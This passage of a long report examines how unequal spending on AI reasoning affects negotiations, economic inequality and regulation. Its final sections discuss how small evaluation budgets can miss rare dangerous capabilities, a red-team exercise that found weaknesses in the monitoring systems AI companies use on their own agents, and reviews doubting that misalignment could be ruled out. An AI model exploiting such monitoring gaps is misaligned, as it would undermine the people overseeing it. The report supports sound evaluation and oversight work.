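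Large errors are easier to spot. A user will probably notice when an agent goes over budget, and a seller can compare the price with the cost of the goods. But people can't rely on their own sense of whether a persuader misled them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' belief that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### Whether rivalry makes everyone spend more

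The contest formula can also show how much rivals have reason to spend. Suppose two companies are fighting over $10,000, and the quality of each side's work is proportional to what it spends. At s = 1, each does best by spending $2,500. Both still win half the time, as they would if each had spent only a dollar, so nearly $5,000 has gone on computation without changing either side's chances. For two equal sides with a prize of V, the best amount is:

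spending per side = s × V / 4 (for s up to 2)

Test-time compute weakens this pressure if quality rises much more slowly than spending. Suppose quality is proportional to spending to the power 0.1, so that ten times the money makes an assistant only 26% better. A contest with an exponent of s = 5 in quality then has an exponent of 0.5 in spending, and each side does best by spending $1,250 instead.

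If one side can afford only $50 in that contest, the other does best by spending $800 and wins 80% of the time. The richer side spends less than it would against an equally rich rival but wins more often. These figures depend on the assumed link between money and quality, which nobody has measured for bargaining or litigation.

*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models a similar race among young researchers applying for academic places in the age of AI. Each applicant has a reason to send stronger signals of ability, but the group is worse off when they all do. An applicant who stopped alone would fall behind the others.

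Unequal budgets may intensify competition between agents. In *SCARCE* (2026), a simulation of coding agents that bid against one another, average bids rose over time when the agents had unequal budgets and tended to fall when the budgets were equal. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the richer agent won 84% of contested rounds while its budget was full. With GLM-5.3, the richer agent bid too much early on and ran short. The agents competed on how much they could bid, so these results don't show that the richer agent reasoned better.

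Spending by both sides can increase their combined gains. In Liang and Xu's test, more reasoning led to faster agreements. After a deduction for delay, the negotiations achieved 78.5% of the greatest possible gains at high effort and 70.7% at low effort. Liu and colleagues tested a trading game in which each side held goods that the other valued more, and the combined gains were highest when both used the expensive method. Spending by both sides is most wasteful when the prize is fixed, as with a single job or a disputed sum of money.

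### How a platform could even the sides

A marketplace could give everyone the same model, as Project Deal did in its all-Opus markets. That removes the difference in quality, but customers then depend on whoever supplies the agent. A marketplace that earns a commission on the sale price, for example, has a reason to favour sellers. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out that under American agency law an agent must be loyal to the person it represents, keep their secrets and stay within its authority. Benchmarks that count deals and profits don't measure whether an agent meets these duties.

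Simple, inexpensive checks can protect users of weaker models. Software can reject any contract that would lose the user money, or any purchase above the budget. In the auction experiment, Khaleti and colleagues compared each bid with the numbers in the model's reasoning. When the bid didn't match, a calculator set it instead. With reasoning limited to 768 tokens, the models closed 84–100% of the gap with this check, up from 42–85% without it.

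Rules about how agents communicate can also change who wins, though not always as intended. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share in negotiations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini rose from 39.8% to 64.1%. The weakest tier of models also reached agreement less often, in 90.6% of negotiations instead of 96.8%. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), however, found that structured protocols gave better results than free conversation, so the effect probably depends on the rules. A platform could first test its rules in a simulation such as *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source environment where customers' agents find businesses and deal with the businesses' agents.

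Limiting length and speed is another option, since those limits removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters. Many courts already limit the length of written arguments. But a richer side can still spend more on choosing its words, and the audience gets less information. *Asymmetric Rationality* (2025) studies this kind of trade-off, in which a decision-maker with limited capacity needs information from more sophisticated parties but must guard against manipulation.

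Disclosure would help most if it showed people what a good deal looks like. Recent prices for comparable goods would let a buyer with a weak agent, or none, recognise a bad offer. Naming the other side's model would help less, because a capable model can be a weak seller. Hackenburg and colleagues report that researchers have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. Fixed prices would remove haggling altogether, provided the seller charges everyone the same.

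Even an unequal contest between agents may be fairer than one in which consumers have no agent. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Agentic Inequality* that companies' agents could outmatch consumers', but they also argue that widely available agents could compare prices, negotiate and detect deceptive practices for people who now do this alone. Suppose a consumer's work is a fifth the quality of a company's, so that the consumer wins 17% of disputes at s = 1. If a cheap agent raises the consumer's work to the company's old standard while the company's work improves by 20%, the consumer wins 45%.

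## What tiered ability does to inequality between people, firms and countries

In Project Deal, a stronger model was worth a couple of dollars on a typical sale. That matters little in a single sale, but the gains can accumulate over a lifetime if the same people have the better assistant for every purchase, job application and dispute. AI can also reduce inequality, because in many experiments an assistant helped the least skilled workers most. The overall effect depends on who gets which assistant, and on how much that matters compared with a user's skill, time and money.

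### Availability, quality and quantity

Sharp and colleagues use the term "agentic inequality" for differences in power and opportunity that come from unequal access to AI agents. They distinguish between the availability of agents, their quality, and the number a person can run. Quality includes intelligence, reliability, speed and access to tools. It also includes disposition, since an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service.

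Differences in the number of agents and in their success rates multiply each other. Suppose one person runs a single agent that completes 20% of its jobs, and another runs ten agents that each complete 40%. If all the agents attempt jobs at the same rate, the second person gets 20 times as much finished work.

Earlier digital divides mostly concerned tools that people had to operate themselves. Someone with a faster computer could still use it for only so many hours a day. Agents loosen that limit because they pursue goals for the user. One parent could have agents look for scholarships, tutors and school places all day, while another looks for an hour after work. Sharp and colleagues add that agents compete directly with each other, as they did in Project Deal.

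Delegating work to AI agents could help most where people lack time or expertise. Sharp and colleagues suggest that public agents could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who find the paperwork hardest, and that cheap agents could let a small company do work that once needed a large staff. They also expect diminishing returns on many tasks, where a "good enough" agent would be nearly as useful as an expensive one. They present these effects as possibilities and do not measure their size.

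### Whether AI helps weaker workers most

The first experiments found that AI helped weaker workers catch up. They tested ChatGPT on professional writing (Noy and Zhang) and studied AI use by management consultants (Dell'Acqua and colleagues), customer-support agents (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) and software developers (Cui and colleagues). Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*. In the table, SD means standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

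| Study | People | Average effect of AI | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 444 professionals | Quality up 0.45 SD, time down 0.83 SD | Weaker performers |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | 12.2% more tasks, done 25.1% faster | Weaker half improved 43%, stronger half 17% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 support agents | 15% more issues resolved per hour | Novices and weaker agents, up 30–34% |
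| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers | 26% more tasks completed | Less experienced developers |

Each of these studies compared people in similar jobs, whom employers had already selected for similar abilities. Cruces and colleagues tested whether AI also narrows the gap between people with different levels of education. In late 2025, they asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer a message from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Without AI, the better-educated group scored 0.548 SD higher. With an assistant based on GPT-4.1, both groups did better and the gap fell by about three-quarters, to 0.139 SD.

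The assistant narrowed the gap in results more than the gap in skill. In a follow-up without AI, less-educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better than less-educated people who hadn't, but they were still 0.200 standard deviations behind better-educated people who had used it.

Weaker workers may also gain more because they use AI more. In a field experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that usage was 39.3% among the customer-service agents with the lowest ratings and 18.3% among those with the highest.

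Other studies found the reverse. Cruces and colleagues cite data on more than 160,000 software developers, where experienced developers made most of the gains. They also cite a university debating competition where stronger participants benefited more. When Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser, average revenues and profits did not change significantly, but entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost.

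*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers an explanation that fits most of these results. AI narrowed gaps when it supplied expertise that weaker users lacked, or worked on tasks it could do reliably. The customer-support assistant, for example, had learned from the conversations of the company's best agents. Gaps widened when users had to decide for themselves which advice to accept, as the Kenyan entrepreneurs did. Even skilled people can misjudge AI advice. On a task beyond GPT-4's ability, consultants who used it were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026).

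If that explanation is right, extra test-time compute could reduce inequality among the people who have it, because a smarter assistant is reliable on more tasks. People with a cheaper assistant would more often get plausible but faulty advice, and would need their own expertise to notice the faults.

### When better-off people have the better assistant

In most of these experiments, everyone who got an assistant got the same one. The Argentine results can illustrate what might happen if access were unequal. The assistant raised the less-educated group's score by 1.242 SD and the better-educated group's by 0.834 SD. If only the better-educated group had used it, their lead would have been 1.382 SD, about two and a half times the 0.548 SD gap without AI. If only the less-educated group had used it, they would have led by 0.694 SD.

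A difference between tiers of AI is less extreme than a difference between having AI and having none. To restore the original gap in Argentina, a better assistant would have to raise the better-educated group's score by a further 0.41 SD. For comparison, in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators worked with one of 13 models or with none. Ten times as much training compute raised the grades of their work by 0.18 SD and their earnings per minute by 16.1%.

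At that rate, a gain of 0.41 SD would take about 190 times as much training compute. This comparison is rough because translation differs from solving a business problem and the two studies measured scores on different scales. It suggests that having a decent assistant at all matters more than having the best one, at least on tasks both can do.

Merali also found that better models brought gains four times as large for lower-skilled translators as for higher-skilled ones. The workers who would benefit most from a better model are therefore often the least able to afford it. The gap between lower- and higher-skilled workers should narrow if employers give everyone the better model, but it may widen if people have to buy it from their wages.

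A later paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), describes an experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers. On one type of task, the time they needed fell by about 10.7% for each year of progress in the leading models. At that rate, someone whose assistant was 1.4 years behind the leading models would take about 17% longer, which could matter to a freelancer competing on price.

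In tutoring, a cheaper model often comes close to an expensive one. *FairTutor* (2026) found that on 78% of students' questions, the cheap tutor's answer scored within half a point of the premium tutor's. A pupil with the cheap tutor would do about as well most of the time, but might fall behind if the remaining questions covered the material they found hardest.

Higher productivity does not guarantee higher pay, and studies of wages disagree about who benefits. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) found that working in a job exposed to AI was associated with higher wages for people with little education and lower wages for the most educated. In the United States, by contrast, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo found in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* that real wage growth fell by 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter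 of workers in exposed occupations, with no significant effect on top earners. Both studies measured how much AI could do or was doing in a job, so neither shows what happens when workers have assistants of different quality.

### Who pays for AI

*Not quite mAInstream* (Bank of America Institute, 2026) uses the bank's payment data to estimate that only about 3% of households paid for AI themselves in early 2026. Some 60% of those households spent $20 or less a month, and 7% spent more than $100. That 7% is about one in 500 of all households, so a gap between premium subscribers and everyone else would put only a tiny group ahead.

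Richer people are more likely to pay for AI. Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens* reports that in the first quarter of 2026 about 5% of US cardholders with incomes above $150,000 paid for at least one AI service, compared with 2.4% in the lowest income group. The gap grew from 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points in a year. But the share paying roughly doubled in both groups, so high earners were a little more than twice as likely to pay in both years. The data come from personal cards and leave out AI services that employers bought.

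People with different incomes also use different services. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 5,000 US adults in March and April 2026. The table shows the household incomes of people who had used each service in the past week.

| Service | Under $50,000 | $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6% | 80% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 15% | 64% |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 60% |
| Google Gemini | 20% | 56% |
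| Meta AI | 32% | 37% |
| All US adults | 24% | 50% |

These differences can't come from subscription prices alone, because all of these services have free versions. Occupation probably explains part of the pattern, since programmers use Claude heavily and often earn high salaries. The Claude figures are also based on only 201 users.

Education and income matter more for AI use at work than for private use. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* reports that 57% of people in a national survey used generative AI for personal purposes and about one in five used it professionally. Professional use rose sharply with education and income. Many of those workers have to find their own assistant. In an Ipsos (2026) survey of 373 people who had used AI for work, a third said they had used a tool their employer paid for, half had used their own subscription or a free service, and another 11% had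 done both.

Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* found that people with employer-paid subscriptions were far more likely to use AI for work than free users, with people who paid for their own subscriptions in between. A better plan may encourage people to use AI at work, but people who need AI for work also have more reason to get one.

Claude users tend to apply the extra computation to better-paid work. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that subscribers chose Opus, then its strongest model line, more often for tasks that well-paid workers normally do. The share of conversations with Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 an hour that such workers earn, and by 2.8 points among customers who paid by the token. Among subscribers, the difference between a $30-an-hour task and an $80-an-hour task is therefore only 7.5 points.

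Higher-paid work also uses more tokens. A June report by Anthropic (2026) sorted work conversations into thirds by the typical wage for the task and found that those in the top third used about twice as many tokens as those in the bottom third. Users in the top third turned on extended thinking only slightly more often (34% of conversations compared with 31%). The larger differences were that they exchanged 53% more messages with Claude and that each reply was longer. This advantage may therefore depend less on money than on the user's willingness to keep working on a problem. Both reports use the wage of the occupation that normally does the task, so a student's request for help with a legal contract counts as high-wage work.

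### Firms with small and large budgets

A large firm can give its agents more data as well as more computation. Sharp and colleagues describe a cycle in which a firm uses private data to build a better agent, the agent attracts customers, and the customers generate more data. A small rival that buys the same model still lacks that data. But cheaper agents also lower the cost of starting a company, because founders can use them for bookkeeping, marketing or programming before they can afford staff.

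Nilesh Jasani, who runs an investment company, argued in Asia Times that the internet and cloud computing helped small companies challenge large ones, and that AI reverses this. He wrote that a large company can fail a hundred times before it finds a way to use agents, while a start-up can't afford to fail twice. He put the cost of serious work with coding agents at $4,000 per developer per month but gave no source. At that rate, a start-up with ten developers would spend $40,000 a month, compared with $1,000 to $2,000 at OpenAI's average for Codex. Whether small firms are at a serious disadvantage depends largely on which figure is closer to what competitive work requires.

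Some firms may be unable to buy the strongest model at any price. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a supplier that reserves its best model for chosen partners, and measures the difference as:

tier gap = (quality of the best model − quality of the ordinary one) / quality of the best model

The gap between tiers depends on the task. If one firm had Claude Fable 5.2 and its rival could get only Opus 5.5, the rival's model would score 11% lower on the Artificial Analysis index (58 against 65) and about 49% lower on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index (21% against 41.3%). The general index would therefore greatly understate the disadvantage to a design studio. The paper predicts that such restrictions will divide customers into two distinct groups instead of spreading them along a range. It also notes that restricted models often become generally available later, which would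 make the division temporary.

### What a subscription costs in poorer countries

A $20 plan takes a much larger share of income in some countries than in others. When Cruces and colleagues ran their experiment, the minimum wage in Argentina was 1,610 pesos an hour and $18 was worth about 25,000 pesos. At that rate, a minimum-wage worker would have needed about 17 hours' pay, or a tenth of a full-time month's wages, to buy a $20 plan. At the US federal minimum of $7.25, the same plan cost less than three hours' pay. A $100 plan would have taken half the Argentine worker's monthly wage.

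Richer countries also use Claude more per person. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that national income accounted for much of the difference between countries, and that poorer countries showed no sign of catching up between August and November 2025. By February 2026, the 20 countries that used Claude most per person made up 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%.

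Claude use was becoming more equal across US states over the same period, though Anthropic estimated in March that states would need five to nine years to reach equal use. The kind of work people did predicted more of the variation between states than income did. States with many programmers tended to use Claude heavily.

Figures for Claude may exaggerate the divide between countries, because free ChatGPT reaches many more people than Claude does. Sharp and colleagues cite web data that ranked ChatGPT's site fourth in India in August 2025. In poorer countries, free access may have spread quickly while paid access remained rare.

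Language can raise the cost further. Jasani wrote that text in non-Latin scripts takes two to six times as many tokens as the same text in English. If so, a developer in Cairo who pays by the token and works in Arabic gets less for each dollar, in addition to having less money to spend.

### Whether skill matters more than the tier

A user's own abilities may explain much of what looks like an effect of a better plan. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of Anthropic's staff said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who used AI at work. Anthropic's staff can use the newest models without paying for them, but they also understand those models unusually well, and many do programming work that suits AI, so the survey can't separate the effect of access from the effects of skill and type of work.

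People with the same AI tool can differ in how skillfully they use it. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found that among students who used AI to learn, the ability to work with AI predicted who gained most, while grades and earlier exam scores did not.

That ability seems to involve more than wording a question well. *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on the same questions, worded as different kinds of users might write them. The models correctly answered 82.4% of questions written in the style of someone with low literacy and 83.4% of those written in the style of a professional prompt writer. Knowing what to ask next, or when to doubt an answer, may be a more useful skill.

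Practice could help people become more skilled at using AI. Anthropic's March report found that people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier had a higher rate of successful conversations. The difference was still about 4 percentage points after adjusting for the task, model, country and type of use. But early users may have been more skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude. The success rates also depend on Claude's own judgment of whether each conversation succeeded.

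Good advice is worth little to someone who can't act on it. An assistant might correctly tell a shopkeeper to buy stock in bulk, but the shopkeeper needs cash to do so. It might write an excellent letter for a tenant to send to a landlord, but the tenant may still lack the time to go to court. In these cases, a better assistant would leave most of the inequality in place.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people a cheap or an expensive assistant at random, and training only half of each group. Suppose success rates were as follows:

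| | Cheap assistant | Expensive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 40% | 50% |
| Training | 55% | 75% |

In this invented example, training helps more than the expensive assistant, but the expensive assistant adds 20 points for trained people and only 10 for untrained ones. Giving everyone the expensive assistant would therefore help trained people more. Giving some participants a cash grant as well would test whether having money to act on the advice also matters. Merali's experiment comes closest to this design because it randomly assigned models to people of different skill, but it did not vary training or money.

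Companies' decisions about which plans include a model could also provide evidence. For example, when Anthropic kept Fable 5 in its $100 plan but not in its $20 plan, a researcher with access to subscribers' work could have compared how the work changed in each group, after adjusting for the cut in total use allowed on the $100 plan.

### What wider access would cost

Advertising is the remedy that requires the least public money. OpenAI began testing adverts for free and Go users in February 2026, promising to label them and to keep them from influencing answers, according to Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026). But one user told the station that she researches products on a paid service without adverts because she worries that companies could skew answers towards their advertisers.

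Adverts can cover the cost of cheap answers much more easily than that of expensive ones. A short answer from GPT-6 Astra costs about 40 times as much as one from GPT-5.6 Luna, the free model. Agents are also harder to fund with adverts because, as Jeff Hancock of Stanford pointed out, a good agent works in the background, so its user spends less time looking at a screen where adverts could appear. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, expected a free ChatGPT to continue but did not promise a free version of the more capable agent that might succeed it.

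Governments could instead provide access directly. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", which would entitle every citizen to a certain level of help from AI agents. A state could run its own service or subsidise private ones, and could require the agent by law to act only in its user's interest. The electrification of rural America is a precedent. Axios notes that nearly 90% of urban homes but only about 10% of farms had electricity in 1930, and that federal loans later helped close the gap. But a government that signs a three-year contract for one AI model could soon be supplying an outdated one, whereas a power line stays useful for decades. Sharp and colleagues also warn that choosing a single provider could weaken competition.

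Suppose the US government bought a $20 plan for each of the country's roughly 270 million adults. At list price, the annual cost would be:

270 million × $20 × 12 = $64.8 billion

That is close to the $75 billion a year that Bank of America's analysts think the whole US consumer market could eventually reach. The $100 plan would cost $324 billion. Not everyone would sign up, and such a large buyer could demand a discount, so the actual cost might be much lower. But 270 million plans is about five times OpenAI's existing subscriptions, and demand for Astra alone had already interrupted its sales. A sudden order on that scale would probably lead to tighter limits or higher prices before it increased use.

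A smaller allowance could be better targeted, because most people need strong reasoning only occasionally. The government could give each adult $48 of metered use a year, enough for one agent job at Astra's highest effort in the earlier example. That would cost about $13 billion, a fifth as much as the standard plan, and the same money would buy more jobs as prices fall. People would still have to judge which problem to use it on, and those with the least experience of AI might never use it.

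Universities and schools can buy access for their students at much lower total cost, though this misses people who never enrol. A school that can't afford the best model for every question might reserve it for the hard ones. *FairTutor* tested that rule and found that average quality rose, but the share of answers close to the premium tutor's fell from 78% to 72%. A school that wants to treat pupils equally would therefore need to check other measures besides average quality.

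Regional pricing would help people for whom $20 is a large sum. The plan would have to sell for about $3.20 in Argentina for a minimum-wage worker there to earn its price in the same number of hours as an American one. Chips cost the seller much the same wherever the customer lives, and $3.20 would cover more than 5,000 short answers from Luna but fewer than 130 from Astra. Sellers might therefore offer poorer countries a cheap plan with a weaker model. Regional pricing would also give buyers in rich countries a reason to claim they live in poorer ones.

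A tax on heavy use could fund only part of this. Even a 10% tax on the entire $75 billion consumer market would raise $7.5 billion, about a ninth of the cost of a standard plan for every adult. Heavy users are also not always rich. A 10% tax would have added $130,000 to the monthly bill of OpenClaw, an open-source project. Firms could avoid the tax by running open-weight models on their own hardware, unless it covered that too. Sharp and colleagues raise a related objection, that forced redistribution of computing resources could divert them from large projects that benefit society as a whole.

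If skill matters more than the tier, training may do more good per dollar than any of these subsidies. Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped raise $500 million in June 2026 for a programme to retrain workers. That is less than $2 per US adult, though the programme doesn't need to reach everyone. Axios doubted that basic lessons would be enough, because the most skilled users have spent hundreds of hours experimenting with systems that change every few weeks. People would need time to practise, and a shift worker with two jobs has less of it than a programmer whose employer pays for the practice time and the tokens.

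## What unequal computing budgets do to oversight

Most existing government rules on AI identify powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them. That measure leaves out the ability a buyer adds by paying for more test-time compute, and the people who would have to check for this added ability often have smaller budgets than the buyer.

### Rules that count only training

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. If training a general-purpose model took at least that many, the Act treats the model as a "systemic risk" and its developer must meet additional requirements. A common way to estimate the total is:

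training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. Ord (2025) explains in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that such a threshold lets regulators concentrate on a handful of models and leave most developers alone. It works well only if training compute is a good guide to a model's ability.

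Test-time compute weakens the link between training compute and capability. In Ord's hypothetical example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. The smaller training run is well below the EU threshold, and the larger is far above it. According to Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, the open-weight reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold, yet matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. Some of that performance probably came from more efficient training, which would make a fixed threshold less effective even if nobody paid for longer reasoning.

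Counting inference as well as training would hardly help. A model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter to write a token, so the 100-billion-parameter model above would need 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP to write 130 billion tokens, as many as OpenAI's agents wrote on the Navier–Stokes problem. That is 0.3% of the model's training compute. Caparelli Piochi warns that the combined inference of agents can far exceed a model's training compute. This can be true across all of a model's users, but even an enormous effort on one task would barely change the total of training and inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* adds a legal difficulty, which is that existing thresholds regulate dangerous objects, while one that included inference would have to regulate how each customer uses them.

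American rules have relied on training compute. A Biden-era executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses the same threshold along with a revenue test. The EU has more room to adapt. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires developers to account for inference compute, and Article 51 of the AI Act lets the AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. Ord notes that California's law does not allow a similar switch to capability tests.

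Ord also suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models trained to reason at length. It would cover more of the right models, but the boundary would be less clear. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can choose for a single call, test for dangerous abilities at that budget, and keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. But a limit on each call doesn't limit the number of calls, so a customer could still pay for 10,000 attempts. When people run an open-weight model on their own hardware, the developer can only disclose what the model might do.

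### When customers pay for the extra ability

The effect on oversight depends on where companies use the extra inference. Ord first considers a world in which they use it mainly in deployment. In that world, trained models improve slowly, and customers get better results by paying for more computation on each task.

New abilities would then spread gradually. Chips that could run a million copies of an ordinary model could run only 10,000 copies of one that needs 100 times as much computation. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people do, so researchers and policymakers could study them before those systems changed the labour market.

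Open-weight models would matter less, because users get the model free but still have to pay for its reasoning. Stolen models would matter less for the same reason. If a model costs $100 million to train and a thief plans to spend $900 million running it, stealing it saves only a tenth of the total. The exception is someone who needs only a few answers, such as how to obtain a biological weapon. That person could afford to run a free or stolen model at a very high reasoning setting, which would make more models good enough for the purpose.

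Governments would also find it harder to track the hardware. A large training run benefits from having its chips in one place, but a company can spread inference over many smaller data centres. Ord expects this to weaken export controls on chips, monitoring of data centres and rules that make cloud companies identify their customers.

### When companies keep the extra ability

In Ord's second case, companies use expensive inference to train their next models. A developer distils a model's long reasoning into a new model, then has the new model reason at length and repeats the process. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification.

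Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. In each round it played 25,000 games against itself, searching through possible moves to improve on its initial choices, and then learned to predict the moves the search had chosen. Within 72 hours it could beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, winning 100 games to none. After 40 days it reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, which is still the level of a human professional. Most of the computation went into training, so anyone who had the finished program could play at a professional level with little computation.

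A language model built like this would not give the early warning that the first case does, because its abilities would already be cheap on the day of release. For the same reason, its weights would be much more valuable to a thief, and publishing them would give the abilities to everyone. The EU threshold counts inference during training, but the duties begin only when the company puts the model on the EU market. Until then, a company could greatly improve its best model without outsiders knowing. Ord therefore wants companies to disclose what their systems can do now and their near-term plans for improving them. He also sees a case for regulating companies as a whole instead of one model at a time.

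Ord had seen no laboratory make this loop work for language models by October 2025, and thought it might stall quickly. But companies can keep models secret whether or not the loop works. OpenAI used an unreleased model for its 722 mathematics manuscripts, and Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an internal model slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Both of Ord's cases therefore seem to apply at once, with customers paying for more reasoning while companies keep stronger models for themselves.

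### What a small test budget misses

A safety test run on a small computing budget can underestimate the capability a richer user will get. An evaluator who tried Claude Opus 5.5 only at low effort would have ranked it just below the small Haiku 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index. Testing with a single attempt can miss even more of a model's capability. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, an open-weight model solved more than three times as many software issues when it had 250 attempts at each instead of one.

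Rare successes are the hardest to rule out. Suppose an evaluator has a model attempt a dangerous task n times and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the chance of success on each try is below about 3/n. A user who can pay for N tries might then succeed at least once with a probability as high as:

1 − 0.05^(N/n)

| Evaluator's failed attempts for each attempt the user can afford | Highest chance of success the test leaves open |
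|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 58 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

An evaluator who wants to show that the user's chance of success is below 5% therefore needs about 58 times the user's budget. If each attempt costs $48, like the Astra job at highest effort described earlier, a user with $4,800 can make 100 attempts, and the evaluator would have to spend about $280,000. The formula gives the worst case. Real attempts tend to fail on the same problems, so the user's actual chance may be much lower.

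Evaluators can save money by testing the steps of a task separately. Suppose a dangerous task has ten steps and the model completes each half the time. It completes the whole task about once in a thousand tries, so 100 full attempts would probably all fail. Twenty attempts at each step would show the danger with a fifth as much work. But the evaluator has to know the steps in advance, and a model may complete the task in a different way.

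Another method is to measure the score at several budgets and extend the line. If Opus 5.5 kept gaining 23 points for each tenfold increase in cost, its score would rise from 58 at about $10 per task to about 81 at $100. The curve could flatten before then, as Astra's did, or a better harness could raise it. Extending the line through Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores with the Standard harness would not have predicted its scores with the Provider Adapter.

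Artificial Analysis and ARC Prize publish what each effort setting cost, so readers can see how much was spent to get a better score. METR runs each model until it stops improving, which comes closer to showing what a rich user could obtain, but only with the methods METR tries. Longer tasks are harder to evaluate because commissioning months of human work for comparison is expensive. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists research on how assumptions affect its time horizons, and on simulating work with models that can complete 200-hour tasks.

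### Who can afford to check

Even a well-funded evaluator is small compared with an AI company. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR estimated that each of its main lines of work could use around $5 million in 2026. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run alone would have cost $6.5 million to $9 million at list prices. According to its *Updates*, METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months by August 2026. That would pay for perhaps eight to eleven such runs if METR bought nothing else.

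AI companies fill part of the gap by giving METR access and tokens for its work. This makes larger tests possible, but the company being tested then supplies some of the resources for the test. Sharing tools avoids that problem. METR has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at very large scale, and at least one government unit can use it instead of building its own.

Regulators and courts can demand documents, a power that doesn't depend on computation. In a copyright case against Meta, court papers revealed that the company had trained models on LibGen, a Russian collection of pirated books. No amount of outside testing could have established that so clearly. But a court can act only if somebody brings a case, and the evidence may arrive years after the relevant decision.

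Journalists with almost no computing budget can still do useful checks by comparing a company's promises with its actions. Individual citizens have the least to work with. Someone disputing an insurer's automated decision can pay per token to use the insurer's model on one important problem, but can't buy access to the insurer's files.

### Why access can matter more than money

Researchers with access to a company's internal systems can learn things in a small exercise that people without access could not learn on any budget. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. In October it reported similar findings at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had worked for three weeks. The labour for the second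 exercise would cost about $29,000 at $120 an hour, but even a billionaire could not do the work without OpenAI's permission.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much depends on the evidence a company provides. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Later evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded METR.

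The next report, in August, had a section on misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess in October was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think Anthropic's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, which a reader with only the public report could not have learned even with unlimited computation.

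METR got much more for the section on automated research, including a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public cannot check much of the supporting evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

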